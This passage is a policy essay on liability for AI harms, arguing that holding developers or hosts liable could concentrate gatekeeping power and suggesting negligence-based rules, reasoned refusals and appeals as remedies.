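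When lawmakers cannot reach the developer, they will look for someone else to hold liable. Zittrain described this in 2006, when file-sharing programs had begun to work without a central website that a court could shut down. He expected pressure to move to software makers, who might have to design programs that they could recall or modify on a user's computer. With foreign open-weight models, the nearest targets would be the American cloud companies and websites that host copies. If these hosts had to pay for catastrophes, they would probably remove any model whose developer could not compensate them. A few hosts would then decide which open models ordinary businesses could easily use, even though a determined attacker could still get the weights elsewhere.

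Large companies would not necessarily welcome this. On July 24, 2026, Microsoft hosted an industry statement in favour of open weights (cited in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*), whose signatories included cloud and hardware companies as well as model developers. A company that rents out computers profits when its customers can get models for free, so large firms as well as small ones can have reason to support open weights.

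### Gatekeepers that already exist

Supporters of developer liability can reply that central gatekeeping already exists. By Trout and colleagues' count, three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments. Even without a strict liability law, closed developers already set rules for their customers, monitor use and refuse some requests. Liability would mainly change how careful these companies are. Damages also grow with use, so a company with a thousand times as many customers can expect to pay far more than a small rival whose model is equally safe.

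This reply is quite persuasive. The history of Section 230 supports it too, since more than two decades of protection from lawsuits did not prevent a few companies from dominating social media. Training a leading model takes enormous amounts of money and computing power, and making users liable would not change that.

But liability to strangers restrains only how a gatekeeper uses its power over strangers, not how it uses its power over its customers. If a developer closes a journalist's account by mistake, the journalist usually has no claim under the liability proposals, while every risky customer the developer keeps could cost it money. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2019) warns that badly designed duties to police other companies can create a large area of unaccountable authority.

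A legislature could reduce that danger without giving developers immunity. It could make developers liable only for harm caused by their carelessness, tell courts to weigh the harm done by wrongful refusals, and require large developers to give reasons and hear appeals when they end someone's access. It could also say that publishing weights is not careless in itself if the developer has tested the model for the most dangerous uses. Developers would still face pressure to check customers, but they would no longer save money by refusing everyone they were unsure about.
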